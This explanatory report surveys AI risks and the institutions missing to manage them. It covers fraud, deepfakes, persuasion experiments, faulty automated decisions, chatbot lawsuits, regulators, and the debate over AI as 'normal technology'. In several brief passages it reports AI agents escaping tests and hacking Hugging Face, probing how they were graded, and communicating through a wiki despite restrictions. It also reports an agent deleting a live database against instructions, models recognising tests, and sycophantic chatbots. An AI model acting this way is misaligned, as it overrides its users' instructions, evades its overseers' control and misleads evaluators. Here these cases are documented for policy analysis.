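# AI risks of the coming decades and the institutions missing to manage them

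## What makes an AI risk acute, and what institutions are for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing text, reading medical scans or finding faults in programs. Its risks range from fraud, which is already happening, to disasters that have not yet occurred. Societies have dealt with other dangerous technologies, such as medicines and aircraft, by building institutions over time. These are lasting bodies or rules with a mandate, staff, money and the authority to obtain information or compel action. For AI, most such institutions are weak, voluntary or absent. Which ones to build first depends on which risks are most pressing, and informed people disagree about that.

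### Frontier AI, developers and agents

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. Because the frontier moves as the technology improves, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. A Chinese writing group drafted the study with contributors from several other countries.

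Engineers train an AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They feed very large amounts of data to a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the "weights") until the outputs improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably from this process and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Because a finished model has no design drawings to check it against, as a bridge does, people have to test it to see what it does.

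A developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier AI models. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the private sector produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. American organisations produced 59 models, Chinese organisations 35 and the rest of the world 13. Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled after release.

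An agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. It can send an email that a chatbot would only draft, then read the reply, run code and book a flight. The United Nations panel treats agents as a new kind of problem for governance, because existing institutions oversee software that keeps a human in the loop, and an agent can cause loss with no identifiable human involved when it acts.

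### Where the harm comes from

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by source. One is malicious use, in which a person or state deliberately causes harm using AI. AI-enabled scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common they are. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers also use AI in cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that helps defenders as well as attackers.

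AI malfunctions can cause harm without anyone intending it, as when someone relies on a fact a system fabricated, flawed code it wrote or misleading medical advice it gave. The extreme case is loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, count a case as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining it, and they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. Events in 2026 have made that judgment look dated. According to the World Internet Conference, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which models under test affected real systems outside the test. OpenAI's model circumvented controls, whereas Anthropic's test environments were misconfigured and left outside systems reachable.

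Systemic effects build up through many ordinary uses of AI, with no single event or culprit. For example, employers hire fewer junior workers, and people rely on a tool until their own judgment weakens. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, so "structural risk" is a clearer name for these gradual effects.

The source of a harm shows whom to act on. Police can pursue a fraudster and a regulator can order a developer to fix a fault, but no single person or organisation is responsible for a change in the labour market. The source does not show how soon the harm will come or how bad it could be.

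### Urgency and potential consequences

An acute risk is one whose harm is already occurring or could occur before anyone could set up a new institution to prevent it. The World Internet Conference provides two qualitative measures that help apply this definition, urgency and potential consequences, without numerical thresholds for either. Urgency helps determine whether a risk is acute, and depends on the harm already occurring, how fast similar harm can spread, and how long intervention would still work. Potential consequences help determine how damaging a late response would be, and depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last, and whether anyone could reverse it.

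Crossing the two measures gives four situations. The examples below illustrate them, and a reasonable person could place some of them differently.

Fraud with cloned voices is urgent. Each case is fairly contained, but the method is easy to copy. Since April 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voice messages to impersonate senior officials, win the recipient's trust and then try to get access to accounts, sensitive information or money. The response should be fast, with reporting channels, coordination among platforms and institutions, public warnings, and remedies for the people affected.

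AI's effects on learning accumulate slowly and could reach a whole generation. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, which the World Internet Conference cites, a tutoring tool that could give answers improved performance in mathematics practice. After the researchers took the tool away, those students scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used AI. This is only one experiment, in one subject, with a tool that had no safeguards against copying, but it shows why such harm is easy to miss, since the students appeared to be doing better while it happened. The Conference recommends monitoring effects over the long term across groups and settings, and adjusting teaching, training and job support as results come in. A slow risk can still count as acute because some of the harm may already be occurring, even where there is time to correct it.

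The risk that AI will help people develop biological weapons is urgent, and the consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop such weapons. There is much less evidence for this risk than for fraud. The United Nations panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed for such work but calls the extent of the risk poorly understood, and Bengio and colleagues note how difficult it is to judge whether material barriers still hold people back. The risk is urgent because a capable open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it is public, even if it is later found to be dangerous. Protection therefore has to come before deployment, through tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which people deliberately look for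 weaknesses. The results can justify stronger safeguards, restricted use or postponement. After deployment, operators still need to be able to take over, roll back or shut down a system. The Conference urges particular caution over advances that could lead towards artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed the best human performance across important fields.

An AI office assistant that puts invoices in the wrong folder poses neither an urgent nor a grave risk. Quality control, human review and user feedback are enough to manage it. A cluster of similar errors, a large expansion of use or a move into a high-impact setting should prompt a reassessment.

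A routine AI error can become urgent when the system has direct access to live data. A bad suggestion from a coding assistant is a nuisance if a programmer reviews it before using it. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform had access to a company's live business database and deleted it, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform then hurried to separate its customers' development databases from their live ones.

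The Conference judges that AI risks are now most pressing in crime, the reliability of public information, and critical systems such as hospitals and finance. It draws partly on a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monitor counts media reports, so part of the rise may reflect journalists' growing interest.

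### Five jobs that institutions do

Institutions that manage hazardous technologies differ in name and legal form but do much the same work. They assess the hazard, set binding limits, check compliance, receive and respond to reports, and learn from what happened. An imagined insulin pump with a software fault shows how these tasks fit together.

Before the pump goes on sale, an independent assessor examines the trial results and runs the device on a test bench. The pump performs well, but nobody thinks to change the battery in the middle of a dose.

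The regulator then sets a maximum dose per hour and requires the software to enforce it. A manufacturer that ignores this limit loses the right to sell.

A year later, the manufacturer issues a software update that makes the pumps restart without the dose limit after a battery change. Inspectors compare the pumps on sale with the version the regulator approved, so they would catch the difference, but their next visit is months away.

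Meanwhile a patient collapses, and the hospital reports it. A nurse in another city catches a double dose in time and reports this near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both reports reach the same official, who sees the battery change in each. Without the nurse's report, the official would have had one unexplained collapse. The official halts sales, orders a recall and has every hospital warned that day.

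Investigators trace the fault to the update and the missing bench test. The regulator then adds a battery-change test for all manufacturers and requires approval of updates, so that future assessors check for the problem that was missed.

Nearly every part of this arrangement is weaker for frontier AI. Developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The United Nations panel contrasts this with medicines and aviation, where independent assessment is standard, and concludes that assurance for AI rests largely on "developer goodwill". The tests are also less trustworthy. A pump works the same way on the test bench as on the ward, but Bengio and colleagues report that models more and more often distinguish a test from real use. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for managing growing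 risks in 2025, but most such commitments remain voluntary, and a few jurisdictions have only begun to turn them into law. Developers cannot recall open weights. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's readiness survey had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The evidence dilemma

Assessment comes before the other four jobs, so slow evidence delays them all. This is the central difficulty in the United Nations panel's report, published on 1 July 2026. The panel calls it the evidence dilemma: policymakers "need evidence to make informed consequential governance decisions", yet "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them".

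The lag has several causes. Developers hold much of the relevant information. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training, which inflates their scores. They also now score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so those benchmarks can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Agents need long trials in realistic settings, which cost far more to build than a set of questions. A model that can deceive may also hide its abilities when it recognises a test.

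Bengio and colleagues give more weight to the opposite error. Acting too early can entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The balance between these errors depends on the kind of risk. Evidence about voice fraud arrives weekly, soon enough to be useful. Evidence about learning arrives late, but schools can still adjust what they do. The most convincing evidence of a sudden, irreversible harm would be the disaster itself, so a government that insists on proof is in effect waiting for the disaster to happen.

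Independent tests, monitoring after release and incident reports can ease the dilemma by providing evidence faster. Another way to ease it is to agree in advance what will happen if a test shows a given capability, so that a rule takes effect only once the danger is better established. Company frameworks already contain such conditional commitments, but they are weak because developers define the thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification.

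The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its mandate is to describe the science without prescribing policy, and the General Assembly excluded military uses from its work. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was free to recommend policy, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's findings are less help in deciding what governments should do, including which institutions they should build. It counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument, found that their real-world effects are rarely measured, and called the evidence that they work thin.

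### Six views

Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which risks are acute and which institutions are lacking. Some people want to put existing harms first and strengthen existing regulators to deal with them. Others see AI as an ordinary technology whose risks will unfold over decades, as those of earlier technologies did. A more alarmed group believes that severe misuse and loss of control are close. Those who worry most about structural risk think everyone else neglects the danger of slow changes to work and power. Some want developers and markets to lead in managing the risks, while others argue that only international limits can manage them, because no country can do so alone.

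## The view that present harms come first and existing regulators need strengthening

The evidence dilemma hardly arises for people who put existing harms first. Fraud, fake sexual images, wrongful computer-generated accusations, and chatbots that feed delusions now have victims who can testify. Laws against fraud, discrimination, and deceptive selling already cover much of what happened to them. The agencies that enforce those laws have staff, budgets, and legal powers that a new AI agency would need years to acquire. On this view, legislators should use their limited time first to help people whose injuries are certain.

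Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published one of the best-known statements of this view in March 2023, after an open letter had called for a pause in training the largest AI models. The four had earlier written an influential critique of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, they traced the harm to what companies were already doing with automated systems, and called for rules requiring those companies to disclose how they build the systems.

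Some public officials also hold this view. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, helped design the European Union's ban on AI tools that "undress" people in photographs. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), he thought the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem, so he targeted the technology itself. In the United States, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law.

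### What incident counts can show

Supporters can point to rising counts of AI incidents. If the pace of January to August continues, the OECD's monitor will record nearly 7,000 incidents and hazards in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total.

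Neither series measures how often AI causes harm. The OECD's software gathers, classifies and groups news stories. The World Internet Conference cautions that press coverage, reporting biases and changes in method can affect the total. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which adds to the suspicion that much of the rise comes from growing press interest.

Editors' choices shape the other database. It gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026) explains that some came from older reporting and that they included a concentrated set from Kosovo. At its average pace for 2026, the OECD monitor would add more than 1,700 records in three months. Counts from two projects that both collect AI incidents from the media can therefore differ more than tenfold, even before considering legal definitions of an incident.

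Media counts also miss many harms. A pensioner who loses savings to a cloned voice rarely makes the news, and a family that software has marked as suspicious may never find out. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing relative to others. These trends are useful for spotting a new kind of harm, but a government can't use them to determine whether fraud is growing faster than faulty automated decisions.

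### Fraud and impersonation

Scams carried out through conversation used to need a person to talk to each victim, but AI removes much of that labour. In the persuasion experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), trained debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers list scams among the activities that a shortage of human workers has so far held back. Voices are also easy to imitate. The FBI has warned about criminals impersonating officials, and the World Internet Conference describes others who used synthetic voices to pose as technical support staff and tricked people into paying fees or installing malicious software.

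There is no good figure for the losses from such scams because so little systematic data exists, and victims often can't tell whether the voice on the telephone was synthetic.

Police and consumer protection agencies are already responsible for stopping fraud. In the United States, the FBI collects complaints and the Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. Deceiving someone out of money is illegal whether the voice used is real or cloned, so a new offence would add little. The gap is in prevention, because neither agency approves voice-cloning tools before companies sell them, and both usually act after the victim has lost the money.

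### Deepfakes and persuasion

Making a convincing fake photograph or video once took skill and hours of editing, but now it takes only an app and one picture of the victim. The French news site Entrevue reports that apps for making pornographic deepfakes have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times worldwide, and that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, contributed to millions of non-consensual sexual images, some of them of minors. Entrevue does not explain the source of either total, so both are rough orders of magnitude. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation identified fifty members of the European Parliament in deepfake pornography, a much smaller but firmer number.

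The European Union responded with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the same day, a grace period ended for providers of older generative systems, who must now mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

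National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can also go to court. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), on the first day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading.

Enforcement lags well behind the law. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a report by Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began. A first-day count is weak evidence of how the ban will work in a year. The shortage of regulators is stronger evidence of the lag. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing regulators under the AI Act, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had appointed none, and eleven other countries had only temporary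 arrangements. Enforcing the ban against websites hosted outside the EU will be even harder. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, nevertheless expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies to adopt better safeguards.

Media and election regulators are responsible for political deepfakes. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a video circulated that falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, and the platform removed it after people reported it. A regulator can press for removal in such a case because the video is public. When a chatbot persuades people in private conversations, there is no public post to remove.

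The best evidence on that kind of persuasion comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who worked mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with plans registered in advance, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

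The top performers among the stronger human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and they chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The shifts below are relative to the control group, on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
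| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed it by about four points. Its lead vanished when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

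In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by less than 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants the researchers reached again, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas a voter on a phone can stop replying. One conversation is therefore unlikely to decide how someone votes. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

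### Automated decisions about people

A faulty scoring system can harm more people than a prejudiced official can, because it applies the same fault to every file in the country and not just to those that reach one desk. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes how the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration used AI-generated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The agency demanded large repayments, which pushed many of the families into poverty.

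Their second case shows how such a fault can arise unintentionally. Designers of an American health system wanted an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. Because need is hard to measure, the algorithm used the cost of past care instead. American hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so these patients appeared healthier than they were and missed out on care.

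In Europe, data protection authorities already supervise how public bodies use personal data, and courts can overturn individual decisions. Both depend on someone noticing that a decision was wrong and that software was involved. They lack a record, made before the software went into use, of how it works and who checked it. The EU's AI Act was meant to supply one through its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight.

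According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also introduced the ban on undressing tools. Legislators thus moved quickly to ban a product that almost no one defended, but gave more time to the companies and public bodies that use ordinary software to decide who gets a job or a loan.

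### Chatbots, delusions and dependence

A friend may question a strange belief, and a doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose the right to practise. A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and may have learned in training that agreement pleases users. The state attorneys general build their case on this tendency to agree. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

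Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate lawsuits in their own courts on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits were already under way, some brought by families who blame the chatbot for a relative's death. OpenAI says that it has age-specific protections many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. No court has yet found the allegations to be true. The lawsuits also describe individual cases without giving a rate, so they can't show how often talking to a chatbot makes a vulnerable person worse or helps them.

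Consumer protection law lets the states act without waiting for a statute on chatbots. They allege that OpenAI misled people about safety and created a public nuisance by exposing residents to danger (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). They want court orders that change how ChatGPT deals with young users, along with penalties, damages and the profits made from young users who came to harm. Such suits can be effective. These ones followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). But lawsuits are slow, and they leave judges to design safeguards that a specialist regulator could have set in advance.

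China directly regulates human-like AI interaction services under rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing features before the rules took effect. Products there changed before any court had heard a case, but users also lost features that had helped them.

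### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The broadest test of existing powers is an FTC investigation that the agency confirmed on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the FTC is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies broke the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and the investigation probably covers harm to consumers from AI systems that escape control. The FTC took its first steps that summer, before OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

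In mid-October the FTC issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies, and that the agency would seek testimony from the companies' top executives. A consumer agency is thus using a general law to obtain information about frontier AI that developers otherwise share voluntarily.

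Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that companies should be liable for the harm their AI products cause, and he declines to treat the software itself as an actor. His position is close to the present-harms view, but his agency has taken a less aggressive approach to business in general. President Trump and people close to his administration point to existing law as a substitute for new rules, whereas most supporters of the present-harms view want existing agencies to have more money and stronger powers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation or what it might do about one.

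### Can existing regulators govern a general-purpose model?

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that existing regulators are enough. A banking supervisor oversees a bank's AI system and a health regulator oversees a diagnostic aid, but both may run on the same model, which neither regulator is responsible for. According to the World Internet Conference, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found in 2025 that a few suppliers provide most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, so one failure could disrupt many financial institutions at once. Other dangers fall outside any sector. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had escaped from a test, and no bank, hospital or customer had been using them.

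Defenders can reply that some existing law is not sectoral. Consumer protection law applies to companies wherever they sell, and the EU's ban on undressing tools applies to AI systems in any industry. They also argue that work on present harms helps address future ones. Brauner and Chan make the same argument from the other side of the debate. They helped organise the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say present and future harms share two causes: engineers don't know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition with little accountability rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them properly. The hospital algorithm optimised a stand-in for what its designers wanted, and a far more capable system could do the same with much worse results.

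Their remedies also overlap: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety research. The overlap appears even in the state lawsuits. Geo News reports that one case, about teenagers and chatbots, demands a limit on developing AI models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

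The shared-causes argument makes a persuasive case for putting present harms first, since people who audit systems for discrimination learn skills they may later need to catch something worse. It gives less support to the hope that existing regulators will suffice. Brauner and Chan want a standards body that checks systems before and after deployment, and an international organisation that sets common standards. An existing consumer agency can't simply become either one. They also accept that work on extinction risk sometimes differs from work on present harms. The biggest difference is timing. Courts and consumer agencies mostly act after someone has been hurt. This can compensate victims and deter other companies from careless releases, but if a downloadable model helped someone make a pathogen, courts and agencies would start work only after the outbreak.

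## The view that AI is an ordinary technology whose risks unfold over decades

If severe injuries from AI come slowly, it matters less that courts act only after an injury, because lawmakers can learn from the first cases. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect AI's effects to come slowly enough for that. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades and left people in charge. A normal technology in this sense can still have large effects. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI will transform mental work as earlier machines transformed physical work, though he doubts that this can happen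 in a year or two.

### Why adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and adoption, which people often confuse. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Organisations then spend a long time rearranging their work. The economy changes only when they do this, and their pace is limited by how fast people change their habits, workplaces and rules.

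Electricity is the main precedent for this view. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power had still done little to raise factory productivity. Owners first had to redesign whole factories around production lines and change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

AI meets similar obstacles. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, as better software allows more realistic driving, which yields better data. This process took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. An office is less dangerous than a road, but much of what its staff know is unwritten, so a system can learn it only by trial and error in that office. Benchmarks don't measure these obstacles. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly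 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests memorised law much more than the judgment that lawyers need.

On this view, faster progress in the laboratory matters less than one might expect. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a safe way to shorten them.

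### Adoption and productivity data

The 2025 essay relied on early figures showing that about 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a computer was expensive while a chatbot is cheap to try, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people use each.

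Proponents of this view put more trust in studies that test AI with professionals in realistic conditions. These studies generally found that AI had a modest benefit and helped people at work more than it replaced them. A few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, had already lost many jobs.

By early 2025, AI already did very well on self-contained coding problems, but Narayanan and Kapoor judged that its effect on real software projects was hard to measure and seemed modest. Even the better coding benchmarks omit much of an engineer's work, because automatically graded tests can't cover what is hard to quantify.

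A year later the wider economy still showed little disruption. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about the labour market. He noted that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. National averages could, however, hide heavy losses in an occupation as small as translation.

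All of this fits the normal-technology view, but it would also fit the early years of a much faster change. *AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

If harm comes mainly from how people use AI, most of the remedies lie with its users. For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor want the companies that build and deploy a system to bear the main responsibility, with safety regulation where the market gives them too little reason to be careful. They find the record of self-driving cars encouraging. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

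Proponents of this view find social media a discouraging example. Social harms are very difficult to trace to a recommendation algorithm, so companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety, and regulators were slow to act. Proponents expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. This is a large concession, since chatbots that feed delusions look much more like social media.

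Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will always be brittle, because the harm often depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. They would rely mainly on defences at the point of attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would also check who is buying the materials needed to make biological weapons.

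Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that research may show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. No measurement could settle the risk of nuclear war in that way.

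They are optimistic because organisations hand important decisions to AI gradually. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off long before letting it run a factory. A deceptive system could behave well in early trials, but they treat this as an engineering problem for developers to solve. This is the weakest step in their argument, because Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in a trial weaker evidence than it used to be.

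The essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against the one about persuasion. They don't refute it, because giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly harms anyone, and the essay had already discounted tests of that kind.

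### After the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit this claim well, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. A defender could answer that an agent with tools and internet access is already deployed, even if its developer calls this a test. This reply may save the claim, but it also means that a regulator who watches only products on sale will miss some of the danger.

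*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published in September, describes hundreds of agents at Hugging Face trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. It also discusses agents that communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and agents that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Many safety researchers see these events as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were describing alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences.

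Treating AI as a tool keeps attention on whoever was using it. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from the test environment and management's decisions, which helps the company defend itself. Besides the FTC's inquiry, they list investigations by a US Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

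The two have become more cautious about timing. In 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues have since founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to watch for early signs of such a discontinuity. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

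### Resilience instead of restricted access

Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, limit the damage and carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to banning risky uses in advance, because nobody can foresee what people will do with a general-purpose model, and to relying on lawsuits, because causes are hard to prove. The same preparation works against many threats. A hospital with tested backups, for example, can recover from ransomware whether or not AI wrote the code.

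"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, which means using measures such as licences or bans on open weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so malicious actors could ignore a licence, and inspectors would have more and more data centres to watch. If thousands of applications depend on a few permitted models, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on restriction also has few other defences if someone steals the weights.

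In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because building them requires enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Advanced chips come closest, but they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that can't keep dangerous capabilities from the public while open-weight models are only months behind the best. To keep those capabilities from the public, a government would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to capable models.

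They also recall that American officials once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually loosened the restrictions, and encryption now secures online banking. The precedent is limited because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful for attacking systems as for defending them.

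Narayanan and Kapoor favor releasing open models, which promotes competition and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control if they are wrong. They recommend going ahead cautiously and staying ready to change course, but a change would affect only later models, since developers can't recall open weights.

### Which institutions to build

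Most of the institutions Kapoor and Narayanan want would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. For cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted searches for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. They also want rewards for experts who report flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. For biosecurity, they would screen orders for synthetic biology, track access to dangerous materials, and have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps. They hope fear of AI will also push governments to spend more on pandemic prevention.

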